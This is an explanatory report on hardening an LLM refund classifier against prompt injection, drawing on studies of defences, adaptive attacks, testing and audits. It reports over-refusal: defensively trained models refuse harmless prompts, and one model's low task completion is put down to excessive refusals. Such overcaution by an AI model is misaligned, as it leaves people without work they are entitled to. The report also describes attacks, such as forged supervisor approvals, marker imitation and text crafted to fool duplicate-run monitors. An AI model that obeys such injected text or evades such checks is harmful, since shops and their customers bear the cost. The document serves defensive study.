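Liu and colleagues also wrote six attacks for an attacker who knows the defence. Some tried to suppress the reasoning, others to mislead the judge model or spoil all the samples at once. None achieved the attacker's task more than 6% of the time, but several stopped the model from doing its own task. On news, accuracy fell to 52% when the attacker optimised the text against similar system prompts, and to 3% when the attacker knew the exact ones. A refund desk that referred every claim without a usable answer would avoid paying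 these attackers, but its queue would fill up. All six attacks tried to make the model do a different task, so they don't show how much worse the 79% could get.

SecInfer took 0.61 seconds per input on one graphics processor, about seven times as long as a single undefended call and about as long as self-consistency. Spreading the samples over five processors reduced this to 0.22 seconds.

### Changing the correct answer

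Another check calls the model a second time, with the input changed so that a different verdict would be right. If the verdict stays the same, something other than the evidence is probably deciding it. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) develops this check for models that grade answers to questions. The grader first compares a submission with the correct reference answer. It then compares the same submission with a deliberately false reference answer, such as "Penguin" for the name of a singer's backing group.

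| Verdict with the true reference | Verdict with the false reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Reject | Correct answer |
| Accept | Accept | Attack |
| Reject | Either | Wrong answer |

The check assumes a blind attack, one whose effect does not depend on the reference answer. In symbols, for a given question and submission,

P(accept | reference a₁) = P(accept | reference a₂)

for any two references. This is plausible in grading, because someone who knew the right answer could simply submit it. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) tests a clear case, in which an attacking model has to write a single passage that raises the grade of every answer it is added to.

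The team used 600 questions from six datasets. For each question, the grader received a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack that only repeated the question in slightly different words.

| Grader | Attacks accepted, true reference only | Attacks accepted, both references | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 15 |
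| Gemma 3 12B | 481 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 371 | 127 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 375 |

The check needs a grader that can treat a false premise as true. The stronger models did this with few false alarms, while Llama 3.1 8B flagged most of the correct answers.

These numbers are weaker evidence about injected text in general than they seem. Both prompts told the grader to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", and the counterfactual prompt added that a paraphrase counts. A reworded question therefore passes if the grader takes the rule literally. The prompts made the attack easier and also told the grader to respond in exactly the way the check needs. The team chose this attack because recent models had been fairly resistant to direct commands in its early experiments. It did not test text written to evade the check.

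A refund desk has no reference answer, but it can test approvals by changing its own rules. Whenever the model returns *approve*, the program could repeat the call with the time limit in the definition cut from 30 days to one. Almost every honest approval should then become a refusal. In the hijacked day-34 claim, the invented supervisor's approval does not depend on the limit. If the model returns *approve* again, the program sends the claim to staff. The shop can measure false alarms by running the check on past approvals. Customers who complain within a day of buying will cause false alarms, so the program should exempt them when its records confirm the date.

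This check would miss the argument about working days. Under the 30-day limit, the customer argues that only about 24 working days have passed, and the model approves. Under the one-day limit, 24 is still too many, so the model refuses. Because the argument's effect depends on the limit, the verdict changes as it would for an honest claim, and the shop pays. The check also misses an honest miscount of the days for the same reason.

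An attacker who learns how the check works could try to create this kind of dependence. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) reports such a failure in a related method, which hides a secret word in the model's original instructions and raises an alarm if the model does not repeat it. Attackers who knew the design could get the model to return the word and still follow the injected instructions.

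## Separating instructions from data and moving checks into code

Schemas, votes and confidence limits restrict or inspect the answer only after the refund model has processed the invented supervisor's approval in the same stream of tokens as the shop's rules. The shop can also act earlier, by making it clearer to the model which words are instructions and which are only material to judge. It can also settle some questions in code instead of with the model, so that the wording of a claim has no effect on them.

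### Warnings, markers and their placement

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt. Yao and colleagues added a brief warning after the question, saying that the article was untrusted and that the model should never follow instructions in it. In another version, they placed the article between opening and closing markers and told the model to treat everything between them as data to classify and not to follow any instruction there. They tried both on 300 news articles. The table shows how often the certain note, which describes the attacker's label as certain, hijacked the verdict.

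| | No instruction | Brief warning | Markers and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 33% (after the question) |
| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 100% | 2% (system message) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | 2% (system message) |
| Microsoft's model | 76% | 0% | 0% (after the question) |
| Jev 1.14 | 15% | 9% | 3% (after the question) |

The warning stopped the note completely on Microsoft's model but had little effect on the language models. It reduced the plain note's hijack rate on those models more, by 13 to 22 points. The rules may work better than the warning because they cover everything in the article, including statements of fact, while the warning covers only instructions. This is a guess, because Yao and colleagues did not test the markers and the rules separately.

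Moving the rules, word for word, from after the question to the system message cut GPT-6 Luna's rate from 33% to 3%. The rate fell to 1% when the system message also stated the model's role and task. Text that imitated the closing marker usually got past the rules when the rules followed the question, but rarely when they were in the system message. None of the versions changed accuracy on ordinary articles by more than one point.

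Placement probably matters because providers want models to rank their inputs by authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise this ranking from several providers' documents. The developer's prompt ranks above the user's message, and retrieved documents, uploaded files and quoted text have no authority. Text from a lower level should not override an instruction from a higher one, however official it sounds.

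If a refund desk faced 200 attacks a month and the certain note worked as it did on GPT-6 Luna, putting the rules after the question would leave about 66 hijacks, and the confidence gate would miss about 48 of them. Putting the rules in the system message would leave between two and six hijacks before any gate. But these rates come from news articles and one wording of each measure, and the team compared placements on only one model. The team's requests to Jev and Microsoft's model had no system message.

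The shop's code should also remove any copy of the markers from a claim before wrapping it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) includes this step in a defence for software that screens job applicants. In tests on 104 synthetic documents, separating the résumé from the instructions stopped every attack, while 16.7% of attacks succeeded against filters without separation. This is weak evidence, because Barach used a simulated screening model that looked for commands only outside the markers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls markers, role labels and warnings useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

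Azizi and colleagues show that an instruction can seem to work until the attacker adapts. They told models to judge options by their definitions and ignore their names. On Qwen2.5-7B, this nearly neutralised the misleading name that had worked best. But when they searched the same 198 names again, they found others that made the model allow every prohibited action in their tests.

They also found that a rule's wording matters even when there is no attack. When they phrased the blocking condition as a negation, the gate never blocked anything under two of their policies. The shop should therefore define *refuse* as "the claim was made 31 or more days after purchase" rather than "the claim was not made within 30 days of purchase."

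### Training models to separate instructions from data

Mixing commands with data is an old security problem. Early telephone exchanges received commands as tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller could get free calls by playing the right tone. Databases had a similar weakness when programs pasted a customer's text into a command. Prepared statements solved this by sending the command and the customer's text separately.

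In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language models. Their software puts the developer's prompt and the untrusted data in separate parts, divided by reserved tokens, and removes text from the data that could imitate those tokens. They then train the model on examples in which the data contain an extra instruction and the correct response ignores it. After this training, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Attacks optimised by a program using the model's internal calculations still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%. Unlike a database, which enforces the separation between instructions and data, the model has only learned it from examples.

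*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) adds the response to avoid to the training data. Each example pairs a response that follows the developer's instructions with one that follows the attacker's, and training teaches the model to prefer the first. Handwritten attacks no longer succeeded after this training, and optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. A classifier may gain less from this change because, as the paper notes, when only a few answers are possible, training a model towards the right one already trains it away from the others.

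Both results looked less impressive in later tests. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the original success rates came mainly from attacks whose only goal was to make the model print one fixed phrase. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest attack whose text could be revised in response to the results.

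Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trace part of this weakness to the training formula. Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, minimises

loss = −ln σ(β(ln [π(g) / π(b)] − ln [π₀(g) / π₀(b)]))

Here π(g) and π(b) are the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to the good and the bad response when the input contains an attack. π₀ is the original model's probability for a response, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

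Suppose *refuse* is correct, but injected text makes the original refund model give *approve* 0.9 and *refuse* 0.1. Once training brings both to 0.5, the loss with β = 1 is only 0.11, because the model has already moved far from the original. Training then does little to raise *refuse* further, even though the model is still equally likely to give either verdict. SecPO instead takes π₀ from the original model's response to the same claim without the injected text. If that response was *refuse* 0.9 and *approve* 0.1, the loss at 0.5 is 2.30, so training continues to raise the probability of *refuse*.

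The team also trained against stronger attacks. For each training example, another model proposed eight attack wordings in each of 30 rounds, guided by how well earlier ones had worked. The table shows attack success on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Where the attacker had several attempts, the attack counted as successful if any of them worked.

| Attack | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
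|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed texts | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Search with up to 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Attacking model trained against the target, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Search with up to 800 attempts, agent tasks | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign looked almost safe until the attacker could adapt. SecPO held up much better, with little change in the model's scores on ordinary tasks. It also raised the average cost of finding a successful attack on an agent from about $6 to $35. That might deter someone who has little to gain, but an attacker can reuse a text that works. A shop can download the trained model and run a compressed version on a single graphics card with 32 GB of memory. A shop that uses a hosted model depends on its provider's training.

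*LTBD* (2026) reports that StruQ-style training on four models cut attack success on one test from between 55% and 94% to at most 1.4%, but a measure of answer quality fell by 4 to 7 points. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and marks data as not to be obeyed. The mark is outside the text, so a customer cannot type a copy of it. In a test with 222 adaptive attempts on an earlier version, no direct appeal to authority succeeded.

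Current designs may not allow perfect protection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues, with a proof, that no model can prevent every injection if instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces their separation. The proof does not estimate how often attacks on the shop will succeed, and the SecPO results show that the rate can fall substantially.

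### False claims without instructions

A model that ignored every instruction in a claim could still accept the argument about working days. Arguments of this kind flipped most of Jev's correct verdicts in the tests by Hu and colleagues. A refund model also cannot disregard what the customer says, because it has to judge those statements.

Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still beat SecPO and found that these often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. They expect future attackers to supply misleading information without any instruction, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install the attacker's software. People fall for such deception too, which makes it hard to specify what the model should do.

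Some attackers already try to influence language models without giving them instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés for text that people cannot see but software can read. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence the screening. More than 90% of these insertions contained no explicit instruction, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. Training a model to ignore instructions would not help with most of these résumés, and an employer would have to check the experience elsewhere. The search covered only hidden text, so it did not measure how many applicants lied in visible text.

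### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Defensive training can also make a model reject harmless text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. A Llama 3 model with StruQ training refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The original model refused at most 4% in either position. An extra question near the end of a prompt resembles an injected instruction, so the StruQ-trained model may partly be doing what it was trained to do.

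Words common in attacks had a smaller effect on the trained models. The Llama models with StruQ and SecAlign training refused 12% and 16% of harmless prompts containing such words, compared with 7% for the original model. Separate filters that screen text before it reaches a model could be much worse. One commercial filter, LakeraGuard, rejected 9% of ordinary harmless prompts and 59% of those containing such words.

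This matters to a refund desk because an honest customer who has since found the receipt might ask the shop to ignore an earlier message. The shop should include such claims when it measures false alarms. Newer models can have this problem too. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of one set of harmless agent tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and attribute much of Claude's low score to excessive refusals.

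### What code can check

For the day-34 claim, the shop has been asking a language model to subtract one date from another, although its order record holds the purchase date. The shop could instead divide the claim into smaller questions.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order belong to this customer? | account and order record | code |
| Did the claim arrive within 30 days? | order record and the time the claim arrived | code |
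| Is the amount no more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds? | payment record | code |
| Did staff approve an exception? | staff log | code |
| Does the passage the model quotes appear in the claim? | claim | code |
| Does the customer describe a fault? | claim | model |

The program pays only if the order and amount are valid, either the claim is in time or the log shows an exception, and the model finds a fault supported by a real quotation. Every version of the day-34 claim now fails. The model's miscount no longer matters, because code computes the 34 days. The invented supervisor is not in the staff log. The argument about working days has no effect, because the program does not rely on the model to interpret "30 days".

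Code can also contain mistakes, and they recur whenever the same conditions arise. If the policy counts days from delivery but the developer counts them from purchase, the program will refuse every customer who meets the deadline only when the days are counted from delivery. Someone who received the kettle as a gift may have no order in their account. The shop therefore has to write down exactly how it counts the days and send cases its records do not cover to staff. An error in a rule is at least easier to reproduce and correct than a model's susceptibility to a certain kind of argument.

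### Parsed values and a plain rule

Azizi and colleagues tested how much protection a model gains when code prepares its input. Their models applied six written policies, including a ban on sending data outside the company, to decide whether to allow or block actions proposed by an agent. Showing a model only the relevant fields, such as the destination, removed attack text elsewhere in the record. The attacker could still add a false remark inside the destination field, and this worked 53% of the time on average.

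The team then had code parse each field and pass on only the resulting value. This removed the remark, and this attack's success rate fell to zero for all five models and all six policies. At the refund desk, a customer might add after the purchase date that a manager has extended the deadline. If the program parses the field as a date, only the date reaches the model. The customer could still give a false date, so the shop should take the date from its own records.

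Parsed values could still mislead the models. Destinations that belonged to outsiders but contained the company's internal domain name within a longer address got through 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. A simple rule in code, applied to the same parsed values, was right on every case and resisted both attacks. In these tests, once code had prepared the input well enough to protect the model, the shop no longer needed the model to make the decision.

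Azizi and colleagues caution that a rule could solve their tasks by design, because they built the tasks from known attributes and stated those attributes in each record. The correct answers also came from rules over the same attributes, so a perfect score is unsurprising. They had no such rule for three public collections of real messages, where the models had to detect prompt injection, attempts to bypass safety training and toxic content. Deciding whether a customer's description amounts to a fault is closer to these message tasks.

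Restricting what a model sees can also remove information it needs. Under one policy, one model blocked about a quarter of permitted actions, but 69% when it was shown only the relevant fields. A shop that reduces a claim to a few fields should check how many honest customers it now refuses.

### Limiting what a wrong verdict can do

For the judgments that remain, the shop can limit the damage from a wrong answer. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly that prompt injection is a problem to contain, because no complete solution is in sight. Information-flow control helps contain it in agents, and a refund desk can use simpler limits.

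The shop could cap each automatic refund at £50, allow each customer one every 90 days, and stop automatic payments when they reach £1,000 in a day. Even if an attacker controlled every verdict, the shop would lose no more than £1,000 a day until someone noticed. Code has to enforce these limits from the payment record, without using the model's confidence. Someone who opens many accounts could still use up the daily total and delay honest customers' refunds, so a sudden rise in automatic refunds should alert the staff.

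The shop also needs a way to undo mistakes. It could release the money only after the carrier has scanned the returned kettle, so that a customer who lies about a leak at least has to give the kettle back. If returning the goods costs too much, the shop could issue store credit that becomes usable after three days and cancel it if a check finds a problem. Customers who are refused a refund need a way to reach a person who can reverse the decision. Closing an account or reporting a customer for fraud is harder to undo, so a model's output alone should not trigger either.

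The shop can divide the work according to what each answer depends on. If an answer follows from facts that code can parse and verify, code should decide, and the model should not be able to overrule it. If it depends on interpreting what someone wrote, the model can answer, provided that the shop can tolerate a wrong verdict and has a way to reverse it. All other decisions should go to a person with access to the records.

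## Testing the classifier before use and auditing it afterwards

The attack rates in the studies above come mostly from news articles, film reviews and agents' tool calls, so the refund shop has to test its classifier on its own refund claims. It should do this before using the classifier to pay refunds and keep testing afterwards, because models, customers and attackers change.

### An acceptance test

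The shop should write down its pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the classifier achieves. In a discussion draft on securing predictive AI, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, similarly expects organisations to deploy only models that meet quality metrics they have defined. The shop should first set a limit on the false alarm rate, based on how many honest claims its staff have time to read. Without this limit, a classifier could send half of all claims to a person and still look safe on almost every other measure.

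Next, the shop divides its past claims into three sets. It uses one set to write the prompt and definitions, another to choose the confidence threshold and correct the calibration, and the last only for the test. All claims from one customer should go into the same set, because near copies of a claim in different sets make the test too easy. If the shop rewrites the prompt after seeing the test results, it needs new test claims. In AI 800-3, a publication on evaluation statistics, NIST distinguishes accuracy on the test questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The shop cares about the larger population, so it should draw recent claims at random instead of collecting memorable ones.

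The shop then runs the classifier on the test claims without injected text and reports fail-open and fail-closed errors separately, because a classifier can have a low rate of one and a high rate of the other. In tests by Azizi and colleagues, a small Qwen model screening messages for prompt injection let through only 0.7% of the attacks but blocked every harmless message. A typed decision model called LAYA-TD let through 76.8% of the attacks, though it blocked only 1.5% of the harmless messages.

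Sending the same claims again, unchanged, shows how often verdicts change by chance. Hu and colleagues measured this noise floor at 0.17% for Jev, so an attack that changes 3% of Jev's verdicts has a real effect. If 3% of the shop's verdicts change without any attack, a 3% change under attack is no evidence that the attack had an effect.

For the attack test, the shop adds text to claims that the classifier has correctly refused, because changing a verdict that was already wrong gains the attacker nothing. The added text must not change the right answer. A sentence saying that the kettle caught fire, for example, might make a claim valid. The safest claims to use are those that fail because of something in the shop's own records, such as the date, since nothing the customer writes can alter that. If the verdict depends on the description of a fault, a person has to read every edited claim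 to check that the right answer is still the same.

Some of the added text should be harmless. Azizi and colleagues added thanks and an apology for typing errors to the end of requests for toxic content. LAYA-TD then allowed 88.6% of the 88 requests it had correctly blocked before the change.

Finally, the shop switches on every safeguard and counts how many attacked claims its program would pay. This count measures what an attacker gains, whereas the missed share measures only how well the gate catches hijacked verdicts. In the first news run by Yao and colleagues, the plain note hijacked 114 of GPT-6 Luna's 189 eligible verdicts, and 76 of these passed the gate. The missed share was therefore 67% (76 of 114), but 40% of the attacks (76 of 189) succeeded undetected.

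A customer who can submit several versions of a claim needs only one to work, so the shop should also count the claims on which at least one attempt succeeded. On 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly, at least one of Hu and colleagues' twelve methods succeeded, about twice the success rate over all attempts.

### An attacker who knows the safeguards

The easiest attack test is to run a public list of known injection texts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how misleading a good result on such a list can be. They adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some attacks came from programs that revised the text after every result, and others from a public competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the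 time. For two defences based on prompt wording, the attack success rate was as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed texts, but rose to more than 95% when the attack texts were found by search.

MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design. The attacks based on full knowledge used text that told the model to ignore the injected request if it was only writing a summary. The refund shop's repeat call with a one-day limit is open to the same trick, since a customer could claim an approval that applies only under a 30-day limit.

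The shop cannot count on secrecy, because customers learn from the replies they get, former employees know the thresholds, and vendors publish their example settings. Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883.

These attackers may have been unrealistically strong. Nasr and colleagues gave them large amounts of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, regardless of the effort required. Many of the defences also protected agents or chatbots rather than classifiers. A customer hoping for £40 may give up after three attempts. The shop should therefore record how many attempts each success took and consider whether one person could share the successful text with many others.

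People as well as programs should try to defeat the classifier. On a subset of the defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The shop could give the full prompt and the thresholds to a few people who did not build the classifier, and let them spend several days looking for a way past it. If they fail, other people might still find one.

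### Comparing a defence with a stricter setting

A defence can reduce wrong approvals by making the classifier refuse more often, which the shop could do without buying anything. On one policy, LAYA-TD under attack allowed 68.7% of the actions it should have blocked. When Azizi and colleagues lowered its probability threshold for blocking an action from 0.50 to 0.40, that figure fell to 10.0%, but the share of permitted actions it blocked rose from 26.0% to 70.7%.

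Azizi and colleagues therefore compared each defended model with the undefended version of the same model, after adjusting the undefended version's threshold until both blocked equally many permitted actions. Suppose a defence at a shop's refund desk cuts wrong approvals under attack from 40% to 15% but raises wrong refusals of honest customers from 3% to 8%. The shop makes the undefended version's approval threshold stricter until it also wrongly refuses 8%, then attacks it again. The defence has added almost nothing if 16% of these attacks succeed, but it has real value if 35% do.

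Across 72 combinations of defence, model and policy, the defence did better than the stricter setting in 45, equally well in 21 and worse in 6. Showing the model only the relevant fields was the only defence that never did worse than the stricter setting. But attackers got past it by writing a false remark inside one of those fields, so doing well in this comparison does not make a defence safe.

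### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the attack test finds no wrong approvals in 300 trials. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

For n = 300, p is 1%, so a result with no failures is compatible with one attack in a hundred succeeding. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. The shop needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%. When the prompt included a brief warning, the certain note hijacked none of 384 articles on Microsoft's model, so Yao and colleagues put the upper limit at 0.8% instead of zero.

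Resampling, a common way to compute confidence intervals, doesn't work when every outcome is the same. In the first news run on Kimi-K3, all 192 hijacks by the certain note passed the gate. Resampling those 192 always gives 100%, whereas the exact formula gives an interval from 98.1% to 100%.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred claims about late kettles, all with the same added sentence, are closer to one case tested many times. Hu and colleagues allowed for this by computing their intervals over 71 scenarios instead of 862 questions.

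The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, however large the sample. The plain note hijacked 2 of 384 verdicts on Microsoft's model, which puts the upper limit below 2%, but the text that Yao and colleagues found by querying the same model hijacked 95%.

### A specimen test report

The figures in this test report are invented. They describe a version of the refund classifier with a schema, five votes and a confidence gate, before the shop moved any checks into code. The shop used 500 claims to set the threshold and 1,000 others to test the classifier. Staff would approve 600 of the test claims. For the attacks, the shop chose 300 claims that the classifier had correctly refused.

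| Measure | Result (invented) | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fit the schema | 4,998 of 5,000 (99.96%) | at least 99.5% |
| Correct verdicts | 968 of 1,000 (96.8%) | at least 95% |
| Calibration error | 0.010 | at most 0.030 |
| Same verdict from a second set of five votes | 994 of 1,000 (99.4%) | at least 98% |
| Honest claims the gate sends to staff | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) | at most 6% |
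| Fail-open errors on honest claims | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | at most 2% |
| Fail-closed errors on honest claims | 18 of 600 (3.0%) | at most 4% |
| Wrong approvals paid, public attack list | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Hijacks by testers who know the safeguards | 261 of 300 (87%) | none set |
| Missed share of those hijacks | 240 of 261 (92%) | none set |
| Wrong approvals paid, same testers | 240 of 300 (80%) | 0 of 300 |

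The classifier passes every test except the last, but that failure means it must not go into use. A manager who saw only the first four rows would probably have approved it, because those rows report results on honest claims, and a hijack can occur without changing any of them.

Even including the attacks in the averages would not reveal the problem. Suppose that 2% of real claims are attacks and that the classifier still gets 13% of those right. Overall accuracy is then 0.98 × 96.8% + 0.02 × 13% = 95.1%, which passes. The calibration error cannot exceed 0.98 × 0.010 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0298, which also passes. Yet if the shop received 200 attacks a month, it would pay 160 of them.

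The next version should take the dates, amounts and staff approvals from the shop's records. It then needs a new test, with new claims and testers who know about the new checks.

### Random audits

Once the classifier is in use, staff review only the claims with low confidence or split votes. They never see a false approval with high confidence and five matching votes, and complaints won't reveal it either.

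Azizi and colleagues found that low confidence does little to help an auditor find attacks. Across 1,410 verdicts that their attacks had reversed, the average distance from the 50% boundary was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 after it. Under attack, a confidence threshold that sent 46% of the inputs to review still left a fail-open rate of 25%. A reviewer who knew which verdicts were wrong could have reduced that rate to zero by checking the same number of inputs.

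The shop should therefore have its code draw 300 automatic payments at random each month, whatever their confidence. If 1% of the payments are false, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

and the audit finds three on average. At three minutes each, the work takes 15 hours. If only 0.1% of payments are false, the same audit finds one just 26% of the time, and the shop would need to check almost 3,000 payments to reach 95%. For errors that rare, limits on automatic payments offer more protection than an audit.

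An audit's accuracy depends on the auditor's evidence, so the auditor should use the order record, the staff log and, where possible, the returned goods to reach a decision before seeing the model's classification.

The shop can audit large refunds at a higher rate and still estimate the total number of errors. Suppose it audits 20% of refunds above £200 and 4% of the rest. Each error found among the large refunds then represents about 5 errors, and each one among the small refunds about 25. For the estimate to cover all automatic payments, each must have some chance of being audited. The shop should also audit a smaller random sample of refusals, because some wrongly refused customers won't complain.

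### What to log and when to test again

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. For each refund claim, that means logging the original text, the records the code consulted, every vote and the confidence before any cap. The log should also include the versions of the model, prompt and schema, the gate's decision, any staff decision and the payment. These logs contain personal data, so the shop should restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule.

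Failed attempts are worth reviewing too. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their text, so early failures can expose an attack before it works. At the refund desk, a warning sign would be three refused claims about one order, each slightly reworded, followed by an approval.

A change of model is the most obvious reason to repeat the test. Where the provider allows it, the shop should request a fixed version, as Hu and colleagues did with Jev, and test any new version before switching. Providers can also change a model without changing its name. To detect this, the shop can send the same 300 old claims every week and count the changed verdicts. At the specimen's stability of 99.4%, it should expect about two changes. Seven or more would occur by chance only about once in 400 weeks.

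A classifier needs a full test after any change to an option's wording, even one that looks cosmetic. Qwen2.5-7B was the strongest model in Azizi and colleagues' tests of agent actions, with an average fail-open rate of 5%. When they changed the permissive option's name to "remediate" but kept its definition, the rate rose to 100% on all six policies. A change that improves results on one task can also worsen them on another. Replacing both option names with neutral letters raised LAYA-TD's accuracy at detecting attempts to bypass safety training from 68% to 86%, but on one agent policy the share of permitted actions that were blocked rose from 25.3% to 36.0%.

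A new language requires new calibration claims, because a threshold set on English claims may send a far larger share of claims in that language to staff. A new product range, a new returns policy or a holiday sale can have a similar effect by changing what customers write.

The mix of verdicts can reveal such changes, but it is a poor way to detect fraud. If 60% of 10,000 monthly claims normally get *approve*, chance alone moves that share by about half a percentage point. Two hundred successful hijacks would raise it to only 60.8%, which a manager could easily dismiss. A jump to 70% would more likely mean that the model, the prompt or the customers had changed, and the shop should stop automatic payments until it knows which.

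### Official guidance

Official bodies ask for many of these measures but let each organisation set the numbers. The NIST discussion draft is the closest match to a refund desk, because one of its two use cases is software that screens job applicants' CVs. It warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it calls for vulnerability scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model. It also proposes including controls for event logging, penetration testing, fail-safe procedures and output filtering. NIST's catalogue of controls defines output filtering as checking that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. A schema check could meet that requirement and still pass a false *approve*.

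NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, emphasises human oversight of actions taken through AI, human-in-the-loop controls for AI-assisted tools and more frequent policy reviews, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

In the NCSC post, David C argues that because prompt injection may never be fully preventable, developers should concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and be wary of any product that claims to stop such attacks. David C concludes that a language model may not be suitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Damianakis and Psounis note that OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023.

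Much of the US material is unfinished. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, records a name change in October 2026 but lists no text newer than the January draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments until the end of March on draft practices for testing language models. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST published another draft in August to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.
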